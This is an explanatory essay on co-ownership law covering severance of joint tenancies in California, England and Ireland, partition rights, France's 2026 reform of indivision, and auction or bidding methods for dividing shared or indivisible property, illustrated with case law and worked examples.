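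Lawyers had long avoided the rule by having the owner deed her share to a go-between, known as a strawman, who deeded it straight back. In *Burke v. Stevens*, also from 1968, the strawman worked in the office of the wife's lawyer and returned her share the next day. Poché reasoned that if a joint tenant could sever with a helper and two deeds, she should be able to do it alone with one deed. The court reversed the judgment, so Frances's half could pass under her will.

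Three years later, Mary Chandler objected to a similar deed that her late co-owner, Frank Carpenter, had made to himself. In *Carpenter v. Chandler* (1983), the California Court of Appeal said she would have been no better off if he had secretly used a strawman. That seems right. With a strawman, one more person knows about the deed, but that gives the other owner little protection if the person works in the lawyer's own office. The court added that Chandler might still have a claim if Carpenter had broken a contract with her, or if she had spent money believing the joint tenancy still existed. In Pennsylvania, as the case of the mother and son showed, a deed to oneself still does not sever the joint tenancy.

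### The three methods

Lawyers in England and Canada usually start from *Williams v. Hensman* (1861), in which Vice-Chancellor Page Wood listed three methods of severance. McClean (1979), in *Severance of Joint Tenancies*, quotes the passage and explains why each one works:

1. **Acting on one's own share.** An owner sells the share or gives it away. The new owner takes it under a different document from the others, which breaks the unity of title.
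2. **Mutual agreement.** The owners agree to hold as tenants in common.
3. **A course of dealing.** The owners never say so expressly, but they treat their shares as separate for long enough, or clearly enough, that a judge can infer it.

The first method is the only one an owner can use alone. Page Wood warned that a course of dealing cannot rest on an intention "declared only behind the backs of the persons interested".

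An agreement between joint tenants can sever a joint tenancy even if nobody carries it out. In *Unilateral severance of joint tenancies*, Woods (2007) describes *Burgess v. Rawnsley*, in which one joint tenant orally agreed to sell her share to the other at a fixed price and then changed her mind. The court held that the agreement had severed the joint tenancy, although a court could not have enforced it.

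Whether an agreement between co-owners ends a joint tenancy depends more on its terms than on its form. Suppose again that Ruth and Daniel had received their house as joint tenants. If they agreed only to sell it, they would own the money as joint tenants, and the survivor would take all of it. If they also agreed to split the price equally, most courts would treat the joint tenancy as over. Unfinished negotiations over a buyout generally don't end a joint tenancy, though Woods notes that Canadian judges are more willing to find that they do.

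*Joint Tenancies Vs Tenants In Common*, a report by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, gives an English example of severance by conduct. John and Angela had made matching wills and each spoken of "my share" of their property. They never gave formal notice, but the judge held that they had shown each other that they no longer wanted a joint tenancy.

A will takes effect too late to sever a joint tenancy, and a partition suit may too. The Supreme Court of California said in *Hammond v. McArthur* (1947) that a partition suit severs the tenancy when the court gives judgment, so filing alone does not sever it if the owner dies first.

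### Three owners and one sale

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara own a house as joint tenants, and Ann transfers her third to Dev. Dev holds it as a tenant in common. Ben and Cara still hold under the original deed, so they remain joint tenants of the other two thirds. If Ben dies, Cara takes his third, which leaves her with two thirds and Dev with one. When Dev dies, his third goes to his heirs.

McClean explains that if Ann instead transfers her third to Ben, Ben owns that third as a tenant in common but still holds the other two thirds with Cara as a joint tenant.

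| What Ann does | Before Ben dies | After Ben dies |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ann, Ben and Cara own the whole jointly | Ann and Cara own the whole jointly |
| Transfers to Dev | Dev owns 1/3; Ben and Cara own 2/3 jointly | Dev owns 1/3; Cara owns 2/3 |
| Transfers to Ben | Ben owns 1/3 separately; Ben and Cara own 2/3 jointly | Ben's heirs own 1/3; Cara owns 2/3 |

Where the law allows it, Ann could also deed her third to herself. She could then leave that third by will, but she would no longer gain a share by survivorship if Ben or Cara died.

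Whether that is a good exchange depends on how long she expects to live. Severance generally produces equal shares (Grocott Barrett, 2024, *Co ownership in the business context*), however old or ill the owners are. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's house is worth $300,000 and Daniel is so ill that he has a 90 percent chance of dying first. Under the joint tenancy, his side of the family can expect $30,000 on average and Ruth's side $270,000. If he severs, each side has $150,000. That is why so many of the people in these cases were close to death. In *Clark v. Carter*, the wife signed her papers the day before she died.

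### Mortgages and leases

Everyone agrees that a joint tenant severs the joint tenancy by transferring their whole share to an outsider. Courts have disagreed about whether an owner also severs it by granting an outsider a lesser interest, usually a mortgage or a lease, when the owner may not have been thinking about survivorship.

The Illinois Supreme Court considered a mortgage in *Harms v. Sprague* (1984). William and John Harms were brothers who owned land as joint tenants. In 1981, John's friend Charles Sprague bought a home from Carl and Mary Simmons for $25,000, paying $18,000 in cash and signing a note for the rest. John co-signed the note and, without William's knowledge, gave the Simmonses a mortgage on his half of the brothers' land. John died that December and left everything to Sprague.

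Sprague would have inherited half of the land if the mortgage had severed the joint tenancy; otherwise, William owned all of it. The answer depended on whether a mortgage transfers title. Under the older "title theory", the borrower transfers title to the lender as security, which breaks the unity of title. Under the "lien theory", the borrower keeps the title and the lender has only a claim against the property. Illinois judges had come to accept the lien theory, so the court held that John's mortgage had not severed the joint tenancy. It also held that the lien had ended with John's interest at his death, so William took the land free of the mortgage and the Simmonses lost their security.

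A lender who knows this rule has little reason to accept one joint tenant's interest as security. Mattis (1987) points out that an owner may then have to sever the joint tenancy just to borrow. She proposes that the lien survive the borrower's death if the other joint tenant was told about the mortgage.

The Supreme Court of California took a similar approach to leases in *Tenhet v. Boswell* (1976). Raymond Johnson and Hazel Tenhet owned a property as joint tenants. Johnson leased it to Boswell for ten years, allegedly without Tenhet's knowledge, and died about three months later. Some authorities thought that a lease severed a joint tenancy permanently, because the owner who granted it had temporarily given up the right to possess the property. Others thought the severance lasted only as long as the lease.

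Justice Mosk rejected both views. In California, a joint tenancy exists only if the owners' document expressly creates one, so he would not find that an owner had ended it without clear evidence that the owner wanted to. Johnson's lease expired when he died, and Tenhet took the property without a tenant. Mosk reasoned that an owner could otherwise lease valuable land for 99 years at a dollar a year and leave the survivor with very little.

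This is hard on a tenant who did not know that the landlord was only a joint tenant. Mosk answered that a prudent tenant would search the title first, though he admitted that the cost would often be a burden for someone renting a home. McClean, writing three years later about English and Canadian law, found that most of the later authorities treated a lease as a complete severance.

The California and Illinois rule is still the better one. A lender or tenant can ask for both owners' signatures, but the other joint tenant may not know about the mortgage or lease. Under the opposite rule, William would have lost his right to John's half because John did a favour for a friend.

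### Do courts still care about the four unities?

In the 1950s, a series of articles in American law reviews urged courts to abandon the four unities and ask what the owners had intended. Helmholz (1998), in *Realism and Formalism in the Severance of Joint Tenancies*, argues that courts had rejected the four unities requirement in practice, even though courts in West Virginia in 1983 and Pennsylvania in 1991 still described the unities as essential. His evidence comes from cases about deeds to oneself, contracts to sell and divorce.

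In *Riddle*, for example, Poché recited the four unities near the start of his opinion, but he upheld the deed because a contrary rule would defeat "the clear intention of the grantor". Mosk also cited the unities in *Tenhet* but decided the case on whether Johnson had clearly wanted to end the joint tenancy.

*Harms* fits the argument less well. John's will suggests that he would have been happy for Sprague to have his half of the land, but the court considered only whether the mortgage had transferred title. Wills are an even clearer exception, because a joint tenant who leaves her half to her daughter has made her intention obvious but has not severed the joint tenancy. Courts may follow an owner's intention, but only if the owner acted on it in a recognised way while alive.

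Helmholz also warns that the shift towards intention increases the risk of fraud. If an owner can end the right of survivorship just by signing a paper, she can keep it in a drawer and decide later whether to show it to anyone.

### The deed in the drawer

In *Burke v. Stevens*, the court upheld a wife's severance of a joint tenancy even though her husband had not been told. The couple had jointly owned a 60-acre orange grove for about 19 years when she asked her lawyer about severing, because she wanted to leave her half to the children of her former marriage. The lawyer kept the severance deeds in his office. After she died, her husband argued that if he had died first, she could have suppressed the deeds and taken the whole grove. The court called this theory "pure guess", according to *Recording Severance of Joint Tenancy* (Murphy, 1984), a memorandum for the commission that advises California's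 legislature on law reform.

The law gave Mrs. Burke a valuable opportunity to cheat, though nobody had shown that she planned to. Suppose Ruth and Daniel are equally likely to die first, and Ruth secretly deeds her half of their $300,000 house to herself. If she dies first, her heirs produce the deed and claim half the house. If Daniel dies first, she destroys the deed and keeps the whole house.

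| | If Ruth dies first | If Daniel dies first | Average for Ruth's side | Average for Daniel's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No severance | Daniel takes $300,000 | Ruth takes $300,000 | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Open severance | $150,000 to each side | $150,000 to each side | $150,000 | $150,000 |
| Secret severance | $150,000 to each side | Ruth takes $300,000 | $225,000 | $75,000 |

An open severance ends the gamble on who dies first for both Ruth and Daniel, while a secret one ends it only for Ruth. Her $75,000 gain comes entirely from Daniel's side.

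Judges can sometimes use the ordinary law of deeds to stop an owner from severing in secret. In *Re Sammon*, a 1979 Ontario case that Woods describes, a husband gave his lawyer a severing deed but asked him not to register it until after his death, in case his wife found out. The court held that the deed had no effect because there was no clear proof that he meant it to bind him immediately. This works only if the evidence shows that the owner wanted to be able to change his mind. If a husband told his lawyer that the deed was to take effect at once, and then put it in a safe, a court might well uphold it.

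### California's answer: put it on record

In 1984 the commission sponsored a bill to let one joint tenant sever by a written declaration if the owner recorded it before dying. The bill passed the state Assembly 71 to 0. The Senate then removed the recording requirement at the request of the State Bar's legislative office. The bar's own estate-planning section had wanted to keep the requirement to guard against "phantom" declarations that would appear or disappear depending on who died first. In a memorandum, Murphy recommended trying again, and legislators amended the law in 1985.

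Section 683.2 of the Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, now provides that a severing deed or declaration does not end the other owners' right of survivorship unless the severing owner records it in the property's county before dying. However, if the owner signs in front of a notary no more than three days before dying, someone can still record the document up to seven days after the death. Frances Riddle signed 20 days before her death, too early for this exception, so she would have had to record her deed before she died.

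The rule makes a hidden deed nearly useless, because the deed does not protect Ruth's heirs until she records it, and she cannot make it disappear afterward. If Daniel dies first, his heirs can find the recorded deed and claim his half. Under the deathbed exception, she can gamble on an unrecorded deed for only a few days.

Joint tenants in California can also sever without recording. In *Estate of England* (1991), a man's will could not sever under the statute because he had neither recorded it nor had it notarized, but the California Court of Appeal noted that the statute leaves "other means" of severance available. Section 683.2 also exempts written agreements between all the joint tenants from the recording requirement. No joint tenant can gain by secretly destroying such an agreement if the others have copies.

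Daniel probably doesn't check the land records, so he may not learn of a recorded severance. He could keep paying for repairs for years, believing he might one day own the whole house, and he would have no reason to make a will for his half. The California Federation of Business and Professional Women's Clubs wanted severing owners to also send the other owners a notice. The commission refused because a later buyer could not tell from the land records whether notice had been sent, and so whether the severance was valid. It also thought a notice requirement would interfere with an owner's freedom to deal with her own share.

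During a divorce, California does require a spouse who wants to end a right of survivorship to first file a notice and serve it on the other spouse. The court file then contains proof of the notice, which answers much of the commission's objection. The requirement comes from a statute quoted in *Raney v. Cerkueira* (2019), which the Caselaw Access Project publishes.

### England's answer: tell the other owner

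English co-owners hold the legal title as trustees and can sever only the beneficial interest, which determines who gets the money. Under section 36(2) of the Law of Property Act 1925, one owner can do this by giving the others written notice.

The notice can be a single sentence. *Fantini v Scrutton & Ors* (National Archives) reproduces one that Gloria Fantini addressed to Iris, her fellow joint tenant of a house in Dorset, stating that she wished to sever the joint tenancy and that they would now hold the house in equal shares. Courts have accepted less obvious documents too. In *Quigley v Masterson* (2011, Mental Health Law Online), one owner's application to the Court of Protection, which oversees the affairs of people who lack mental capacity, counted as a notice.

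A notice of severance can take effect even if the recipient never reads it. Estates Gazette's *Kinch and another v Bullard and others* describes the case of Bryan and Sheila Johnson, who owned their home near Ipswich as joint tenants. Sheila was terminally ill and had begun divorce proceedings. In August 1995 her solicitors posted a notice of severance to Bryan at the house. That weekend he had a serious heart attack. When the notice came through the letter box, Sheila picked it up and destroyed it, presumably because Bryan now seemed likely to die before her. He died on August 15, and she died the following January.

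Bryan's executors claimed half the house. Sheila's executors replied that he had never received the notice. Bryan's son apparently said that his father had seen it, but Mr Justice Neuberger decided the case on the assumption that Bryan had not. He still held that the notice was valid, because under section 196 of the same Act it is enough to leave a notice at the recipient's last known home. An earlier court had thought this would be enough even if the notice slipped under the linoleum or a dog ate it. Sheila's change of mind made no difference either, because Parliament could not have meant judges to investigate what the sender of a notice was thinking.

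Sheila had done what critics of secret severance fear, and it failed. Neuberger also said that if she had hidden the notice, her own executors could not have relied on it, because a sender who deliberately keeps a notice from the other owner cannot claim to have given it. An owner in England who hides her own notice therefore risks losing out no matter which owner dies first.

Proof can still be a problem, as the California commission feared. In a 2014 decision on BAILII, a free database of British and Irish judgments, a severance of a London property failed because there was too little evidence that anyone had served the notice. An owner can largely avoid this problem by sending the notice by registered post, because section 196 treats a registered letter as served unless the post office returns it undelivered.

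### Ireland's answer: ask first

Irish law goes further, making a joint tenant's transfer of an interest in the land void unless all the other joint tenants have consented in writing beforehand, under section 30 of the Law Reform Commission's *Land And Conveyancing Law Reform Act 2009*. A court can dispense with their consent under section 31. In the bill that preceded the Act, the test was whether they were withholding it unreasonably. The owners can still sever together, by agreement or by conduct. McClean reports a similar rule in Saskatchewan by the 1970s, where a joint tenant could not register a transfer without the others' written consent.

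These rules restrict sales as well as severance. If Ruth and Daniel were joint tenants in Ireland, Daniel could not sell his half to an outsider without Ruth's consent or a court order.

Woods defended the Irish proposal while it was still a bill, arguing that people who had agreed to a joint tenancy should change it only by agreement. The Law Reform Commission had made the same point in 2004, saying that unilateral severance was contrary to the idea that people should honour agreements they freely make. John Mee, a law professor, disagreed with Woods. He wanted to keep unilateral severance and consider requiring notice to the other owner.

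The argument from agreement is weaker than it looks. Joint tenants had been able to sever for centuries, so an owner who understood the law accepted that risk. Mee suspected that many owners did not understand it, which supports Woods, because they may have thought they were agreeing to a permanent arrangement. But in *Riddle*, Poché pointed out that owners can already create unbreakable survivorship by taking the property for their joint lives, with the whole going to the survivor. A general ban would impose that arrangement on owners who did not choose it.

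Woods also thought that a notice would provoke a fight. A wife who received one might start divorce proceedings at once, even though the couple could have negotiated a severance that let her stay in the house. This is plausible, but Woods gives no evidence of how often it happens. And an owner who expects to outlive the other has little reason to negotiate. In the earlier example, where Daniel was seriously ill, consenting would cost Ruth's side an average of $120,000.

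Daniel could ask a court to dispense with her consent, but he might die before it ruled. Frances Riddle had 20 days left to live, and Bryan Johnson died 12 days after Sheila signed her notice. A consent rule works worst for the people who most need to sever, because the other owner can get the whole property by waiting for them to die.

In the Irish case *McCarthy v McCarthy*, which Woods recounts, a wife tried to sever the joint tenancy of a home and a 58-acre farm so that she could leave her share to her children. An earlier law, the Family Home Protection Act 1976, required a spouse's written consent to any transfer of an interest in the family home. The judge had considerable sympathy for her but held her deed void.

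Woods's best argument is that once the severing owner dies, the survivor co-owns her home with the dead owner's heirs, who can ask for it to be sold. Woods imagines a wife whose violent husband drives her out, severs the joint tenancy and dies. His heirs might then force a sale before she could move back in. Notice of the severance would warn her but would not prevent the sale.

A veto would provide that protection, but it would also let the violent husband stop his wife from leaving her half to her children. Woods herself describes a more precise remedy, which an American writer named Carrozzo proposed for couples. Each owner could leave half of the home by will, but the survivor would have the right to live there for life. Frances Riddle could then have chosen who inherited her half, and Jack could have stayed on the land. Her heirs would have had to wait until he died to take possession,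 perhaps for decades.

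## Should a co-owner be free to leave at any time?

Partition law seldom makes a co-owner wait decades to leave. In every jurisdiction that Chang and Fennell knew of, a single co-owner could ask a court for partition, although some places require the owners to try to agree first. A family can lose its home under this rule, so the rule needs a good justification.

### Reasons to let people leave

An owner who cannot leave may get nothing from a valuable share. If Daniel could sell his half of the $300,000 house and invest the money at five percent, he would earn $7,500 a year. While Ruth lives there, he usually earns nothing, and he cannot outvote her. The right to sue for partition lets him turn his half into money.

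Partition also stops one owner from blocking everyone else. In France, heirs generally need unanimous consent to sell land they inherited together. A Senate briefing, *Proposition de loi visant à simplifier la sortie de l'indivision successorale* (2025), describes co-owners who refuse every proposal after a family quarrel, and others who never reply because their share of a cheap property is too small to bother with. The building may fall into disrepair, but an owner who wants to act can still go to court.

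The right to leave also matters to owners who never use it. Suppose Ruth lets a room and keeps the rent. Daniel could sue for his share, but she has more to fear from a partition suit, because she could lose the house. She therefore has a reason to pay him and consult him about the roof. If he could never leave, she could ignore him with little risk.

None of these arguments requires Daniel to be able to leave at once. A year's delay would not trap him for life, and Ruth would still have a reason to treat him well.

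### Reasons to make leaving harder

A co-owner can also threaten to leave to get money from someone who has treated him well. Chang and Fennell compare partition to a private version of the government's power to take land, because one co-owner can use it to force another to give up property for less than it is worth to her. If Ruth could not afford to buy the house, Daniel could ask her to pay him not to sue. He could ask again the next year, unless he had signed an agreement not to partition.

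The possibility of a suit can also discourage investment. Suppose Ruth wants to plant an orchard on the farm for $40,000. It would add $60,000 to the farm's value after ten years but only $10,000 after two. Courts usually credit an owner with the value her improvement added. Leaving interest aside, Ruth would gain $20,000 if the siblings kept the farm for ten years and lose $30,000 if Daniel forced a sale after two. She should not plant the orchard if she thinks the chance of an early sale is above 40 percent, even though it would be a good investment if no one could force a sale.

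Partition can also destroy something that most of the owners value. Suppose the 16 grandchildren use their $100,000 farm for family gatherings, and 15 of them would each lose $2,000 of enjoyment, beyond the market value of their shares, if a court sold it. The sixteenth wants cash. A sale would give him $6,250, which the others could have paid him themselves, and would destroy $30,000 of value for them. This loss comes from his power to have the whole farm sold, since his leaving would do the others very little harm by itself.

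### Keeping the right but limiting it

In *The Liberal Commons* (2001), the legal scholars Hanoch Dagan and Michael Heller proposed a compromise in which co-owners keep the right to leave, but the law can delay their departure, give the others a right of first refusal (the chance to match an outside buyer's offer) or impose similar limits. In *Liberalism and the Commons* (2019), Dagan argued that a liberal law of property must actively help people to share property, because it is committed to individual self-determination. On that view, the law should help someone who wants to farm with her cousins for thirty years as much as someone who wants to own a field alone.

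Dagan and Heller, in *Conflicts in Property*, also recommend managing conflicts of interest between people who depend on one another. Their methods include making owners bear the costs they impose on others and running shared property more democratically. Voting would help the 16 cousins, but Ruth and Daniel would tie whenever they disagreed.

The main difficulty with the compromise is that the person leaving pays for it. Suppose Daniel looks for someone to buy his half, and Ruth can match any offer. A buyer might spend $5,000 on surveys and lawyers, then lose the share to Ruth if it was a bargain. Some buyers would make no offer and others would offer less, so Ruth might get the share cheaply. If Daniel also had to wait two years for $150,000, the delay would cost him about $14,000 at a discount rate of five percent. He inherited the house and never agreed to either limit.

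This is a strong objection to long delays, and to letting Ruth match a price that her own right has pushed down. It is much weaker against a delay of a few months followed by a buyout at an independent valuation, as in the Uniform Partition of Heirs Property Act. Chang and Fennell cite a narrower limit in Arkansas, where an unrelated outsider who buys a minority share must wait three years before suing for partition. Under that rule Daniel could still sue at once, though he might find it harder to sell his share to an outsider.

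### Promising to stay

Owners can also limit their own exit by agreeing not to partition. Under the French Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Le Code civil* (2023), such an agreement could bind the owners for no more than five years, though they could renew it. The Swiss Civil Code, reproduced in droit-bilingue.ch's *Fin de la copropriété*, allows up to 50 years. If the agreement concerns land, it needs a formal deed, and the owners can have it noted in the land register.

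Five years would be too short to protect Ruth's orchard, because she would have to plant it before she knew whether Daniel would renew. Fifty years could bind him for the rest of his life, long after his reasons for agreeing had gone. A term that matched the investment, such as ten years, would suit them better than either maximum.

Swiss law also restricts partition even without an agreement between the owners. An owner may not demand it at an untimely moment, or at all if the property serves a lasting purpose. A driveway shared by two houses might be an example.

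An agreement is the fairest way to limit a co-owner's right to leave, because it binds people who accepted it. But families who inherit land together have usually not signed one, and by the time they quarrel it may be too late to negotiate one.

### What France changed in 2026

Under Article 815 of the French Civil Code, nobody has to remain in co-ownership (*indivision*), and any owner can bring about partition at any time unless a judgment or an agreement has postponed it. Judges must uphold this right, according to an official answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. Notaires du Grand Paris, the professional body for notaries in the Paris region, says the court orders a sale if no co-owner buys the share of the person leaving.

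Article 820, as translated by French Business Law, lets a judge postpone partition for up to two years if immediate partition might reduce the property's value, or if a co-owner needs the time before taking over a farm or business that belongs to the estate. A postponement could give Ruth two years to prepare to run the farm, but it would not let her keep Daniel waiting until the orchard matured.

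Parliament reformed the procedure in 2026 through Law 2026-248 of April 7, according to Lextenso's *Simplification de la sortie de l'indivision* (2026), a legal publisher's bulletin. The final text, in the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi visant à simplifier la sortie de l'indivision* (2026), does not change article 815. Gestion de Fortune's *Sortir enfin de l'indivision* (2026), an article for wealth advisers, also concludes that the right to leave is unchanged and that the reform concerns how owners use that right.

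Under the new law, a judge can authorise one co-owner to sell the whole property alone. Morel and Turquois (2026) explain in their report to the lower house, *Simplifier la sortie de l'indivision et la gestion des successions vacantes*, that this confirms a 2013 ruling by France's highest civil court. The sale must be urgent and in the owners' common interest, so this provision would not help Daniel if he merely wanted his money sooner.

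The law also lets the judge supervising a partition settle disputes and order sales during the process, which previously only the full court could do. The Sénat estimates that a complex case takes 18 to 24 months, while *Indivision familiale*, an article on the French financial news site Boursorama, estimates three to five years. The new procedure depends on a government decree. Boursorama expected the decree by the end of 2026 and the rules to take effect in early 2027.

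The rules for Corsica changed more. Owners of at least two thirds of a property there can declare before a notary that they want to sell or divide it. The notary has a month to notify the others, who then have three months to object. If someone objects, the owners need a court's permission, but silence counts as consent. The text limits the rule on silence to Corsica, though Boursorama presents it as applying throughout France. Morel and Turquois report that an earlier version of the Corsican procedure went unused because notaries preferred the ordinary law.

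Elsewhere in mainland France, owners of two thirds of a property can already ask a court to authorise a sale. The lower house had voted to lower the threshold to more than half, but the Sénat refused. It thought the change would upset the balance between majority power and property rights and might have unpredictable effects on businesses that own property in common. Neither threshold would help Ruth or Daniel, who own half each. They would still depend on a single owner's right to seek partition.

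American reformers have added steps to partition because families were losing land too easily, while French reformers are trying to remove steps because families cannot get out of shared ownership. Both have kept the right to leave, which suggests that it is more useful to debate the terms on which co-owners can leave than whether they can.

### What other countries try first

Chang (2023), in *Co-Ownership Partition*, compared partition laws around the world and found that many favor division. An auction, either public or limited to the co-owners, is a common fallback. Courts often combine the remedies. In a partial partition, some owners keep a piece of the land while others take money. Studies that Chang and Fennell cite found that courts in Taiwan order partial partition about 60 percent of the time, and full division and full sale about 20 percent each.

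Allotment, in which one co-owner takes the property and pays the others, can come before a sale or replace it. Russian law strongly favours division. If division is illegal or would do disproportionate damage, an owner who wants to leave can require the others to pay for the share. Under the American model Act, the owners who want to stay decide whether to buy. Under the Russian rule, Daniel could demand $150,000 from Ruth, and she might have to sell the house to raise the money.

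### Asking the owners what it is worth

A judge who orders any of these remedies still cannot tell what the farm is worth to Ruth. She would exaggerate if she could name a high figure without consequence, but she would claim less if she had to share that value with Daniel. Daniel might pretend to love the farm too, so that she would pay him to give it up.

Chang and Fennell propose letting owners state what the property is worth to them, but charging them more if they state a higher value. An owner who wants money asks for a sale. An owner who wants to stay marks the part she wants on a plan, states what that part is worth to her and gets an appraisal of the rest. The court adds the two figures to make her bid. Their example has three owners, but they say two could use the same procedure.

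Suppose again that Ruth and Daniel's farm would sell for $600,000 whole or $270,000 for each half, and that Ruth's half is worth $360,000 to her. If she reports that value, her bid is $630,000, which is the $360,000 plus the $270,000 the other half would sell for. That exceeds the $600,000 from selling the farm whole, so she keeps her half. The court sells the other half and gives Daniel the $270,000.

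Ruth must then pay $45,000, which would bring Daniel's total up to half of her bid, or $315,000. Daniel receives only $30,000 of it, which brings his total to half of the farm's market value, or $300,000. The remaining $15,000 goes into a fund for mediation or running the system.

The table shows what would happen if she claimed something else. In the last column, her half is worth only $300,000 to her, so a sale is the better outcome.

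| Ruth's claim for her half | Result | She pays | Her outcome if it is worth $360,000 to her | Her outcome if it is worth $300,000 to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | Sale | Nothing | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| $340,000 | She keeps it | $35,000 | $325,000 | $265,000 |
| $360,000 | She keeps it | $45,000 | $315,000 | $255,000 |
| $400,000 | She keeps it | $65,000 | $295,000 | $235,000 |

Once Ruth's claim is high enough to win, every extra $10,000 she claims costs her $5,000. If her attachment is weak, she does best by admitting it and taking half of the sale money. Daniel gets $300,000 in every row, so he cannot profit from her attachment by holding out for an auction.

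The procedure still gives Ruth some incentive to understate what her half is worth to her. If it is worth $360,000, she does better by claiming $340,000, or anything just over $330,000. Chang and Fennell expect this kind of underbidding, which does no harm if she still wins. But if the whole farm turned out to be worth $620,000, a claim of $340,000 would lose her the land even though division would still create more value than a sale.

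Daniel also has a reason to lie, because a losing bidder who asked to stay receives a share of his own bid. He could pretend to want the whole farm and value it at $620,000. Ruth would still win, and he would receive $310,000 instead of $300,000. If he claimed $640,000, he would win a farm he did not want. He would have to pay in $320,000 and would have $280,000 left after reselling the farm. Chang and Fennell suggest that bidders might have to show a connection to the land, own their share for a minimum time or post a bond they would forfeit if they sold too soon.

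Honest bidding costs Ruth $45,000, far less than the $300,000 she would need to buy Daniel's half at an auction. Chang and Fennell suggest that if she did not have the money, the court could place a lien on her land so that she could pay later. Daniel might then wait years for his $30,000, so the lien should carry interest. Without interest, $30,000 paid in ten years would be worth only about $18,400 today at a discount rate of five percent.

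A lien would help less if they were dividing the house. Ruth would have to claim all of it, and if she valued it at $340,000, she would owe $170,000. Daniel's $150,000 would come entirely from that payment. If she could not borrow the money, a lien would leave him waiting for his whole share while she lived in the house, much as he is now.

Klerman (2025), in *Efficiency & Diversity*, objects that owners would bargain before the auction to keep money out of the fund. In Chang and Fennell's example, partial partition is worth only $5,000 more than a sale to the highest bidder, but $20,000 goes into the fund. If bargaining cost the owners more than $5,000, it would wipe out the gain from partial partition.

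Chang and Fennell count the incentive to settle as an advantage, and it probably would be one for Ruth and Daniel. Dividing their farm is worth $30,000 more than selling it. If Ruth paid Daniel $37,500 and each took half of the farm, both would be $7,500 better off than under the auction. Klerman's objection matters more when dividing the property is worth little more than selling it, or when many owners have to agree.

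Klerman also argues that complex property rules suit only some courts. Overworked or poorly trained judges are more likely to misapply them, and complex rules give corrupt judges more room to take bribes. He would use simpler rules for commercial owners who have access to credit, since a sale lets each of them bid what the land is worth to their business. Two developers who shared a building plot could bid this way, but Ruth might lose the farm simply because she could not borrow $300,000.

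## What happens when the shared thing cannot be cut, or can be copied?

Two developers can settle a dispute over a building plot by bidding for it. Bidding works less well for a brother and sister who both want their father's rocking chair, which would be useless if cut in half and would sell for almost nothing.

Regan (1973), in *In re the Estate of McDowell*, decided a dispute of this kind in New York's Surrogate's Court, which handles the estates of people who have died. Arthur McDowell had taken a chair from his father's home the day before his father died. His sister, Mildred Hoover, who was the executrix and shared the estate with him, wanted the chair returned to the estate. Arthur said it was a gift. His daughter testified that her grandfather had told Arthur to take it upstairs, but that Arthur had left it where it was because he was short of room. Regan held that there was no gift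 because the father had never handed the chair over.

The chair therefore belonged to the estate, but Regan told Hoover not to sell it to an outsider. He ordered the siblings to take turns, an arrangement he conceded "may sound strange". Arthur could keep the chair until July 1, 1973, his sister would have it until the end of December, and they would then swap every six months unless they agreed to stop. When one of them died, the other would own it.

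### Taking turns

Taking turns is an old remedy for co-owners who cannot divide their property. *Cutting the Baby in Half* (Kuperman, 2011) traces it to the English jurists Edward Coke and William Blackstone, who wrote that sisters who inherited an indivisible mill or house might use it in turn. A Minnesota statute once let court referees give each owner of a mill sole use of it for periods that matched their shares.

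Kuperman thinks rotation is wasteful. Someone has to move the chair twice a year, and each sibling needs another chair for the months without it. Whoever goes first also gets the better deal, because people generally prefer to have things sooner. Rotation causes a more serious problem when the owners can use the property up. Two mining companies that took turns with a mine would each dig out as much ore as possible before handing it over. Kuperman suggests that Regan may have expected the inconvenience to push the siblings to settle.

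These objections are strong for a mine but fairly weak for a chair. Moving a chair costs little, and neither sibling had to buy the other out. The rule about death is harder to defend. Regan let the surviving sibling take the chair, as in a joint tenancy, but neither sibling could sever the arrangement alone. Arthur's son had testified that his grandfather wanted Arthur to have the chair and keep it in the family, yet if Arthur died first, his children would lose it to their aunt.

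### One owner takes it and pays

The main alternative to a sale is allotment, in which one co-owner buys out the others. Kuperman found that courts in at least 15 American states had used it by 2011. Thirteen of those states had a statute that allowed it, and five states preferred it to a sale. The buyer has to be able to pay, and a Maine court refused an allotment to a woman who had not shown that she could.

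Courts usually base the payment on an appraisal. Suppose Ruth and Daniel's mother also left a rocking chair that would sell for $150. Ruth would pay up to $8,000 for it and Daniel up to $6,000, the figures Kuperman uses in a similar example. At the appraised price, a half share would cost $75, so both siblings would want to buy, and whoever had to sell would feel cheated.

Courts have used different methods to decide who gets the property when more than one co-owner wants it. In one Pennsylvania case, both owners were willing to pay the appraised price, so the court took sealed bids and gave the property to the higher bidder. In Vermont, the judge can choose who gets it. In one case there, two brothers wanted the same land. One owned an eighth of it and had a junkyard next door, while the other owned seven eighths and ran a paving business on it. The judge gave the land to the brother with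 the larger share.

Kuperman proposes that each owner submit a sealed bid for the whole object. The higher bidder takes it and pays the other owner half the average of the two bids. The table compares this with three other ways of setting the price, assuming that Ruth gets the chair and both siblings bid honestly. Gains and losses are relative to half of what each sibling thinks the chair is worth, which is $4,000 for Ruth and $3,000 for Daniel.

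| How the court sets the price | Ruth pays Daniel | Ruth's gain | Daniel's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appraisal | $75 | $3,925 | −$2,925 |
| Open auction between the siblings | about $3,000 | about $1,000 | about $0 |
| Sealed bids, at the higher bid | $4,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Sealed bids, at the average | $3,500 | $500 | $500 |

In an open auction, Daniel stops bidding at $6,000, so Ruth never has to reveal that she would have gone higher. Averaging the two bids gives the siblings equal gains and requires no appraiser, and they could do it themselves at home.

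Kuperman's method is vulnerable to dishonest bids. If Ruth guesses that Daniel will bid $6,000, she can bid $6,100 and pay him $3,025 instead of $3,500. But if he bids $6,200, she loses the chair and gets $3,075 for a half that she values at $4,000. Kuperman admits that owners can manipulate the method but thinks the risk will usually deter them. That is more convincing for strangers than for a brother and sister, who may each have a good idea of what the other would pay. If Ruth could not raise $3,500, she might prefer Regan's six-month turns.

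A sale is a reasonable answer when the owners care mostly about the money. In 2001, two baseball fans claimed the ball from Barry Bonds's record-setting home run. A California court decided that they had equal interests in it and ordered them to sell it and split the proceeds. But according to Kuperman, the ball sold for much less than expected, several thousand dollars below one fan's legal bill.

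Bidding can help even when nobody wants the property. In a Louisiana case, hazardous waste had left land with zero or negative value, and the court refused to partition it. Kuperman would have asked each owner how much they would pay to be rid of it. The higher bidder would then pay the other to take sole ownership. This might settle matters between the owners, but it would not necessarily protect the one who left from a regulator who wanted the site cleaned up.

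### Two frozen embryos

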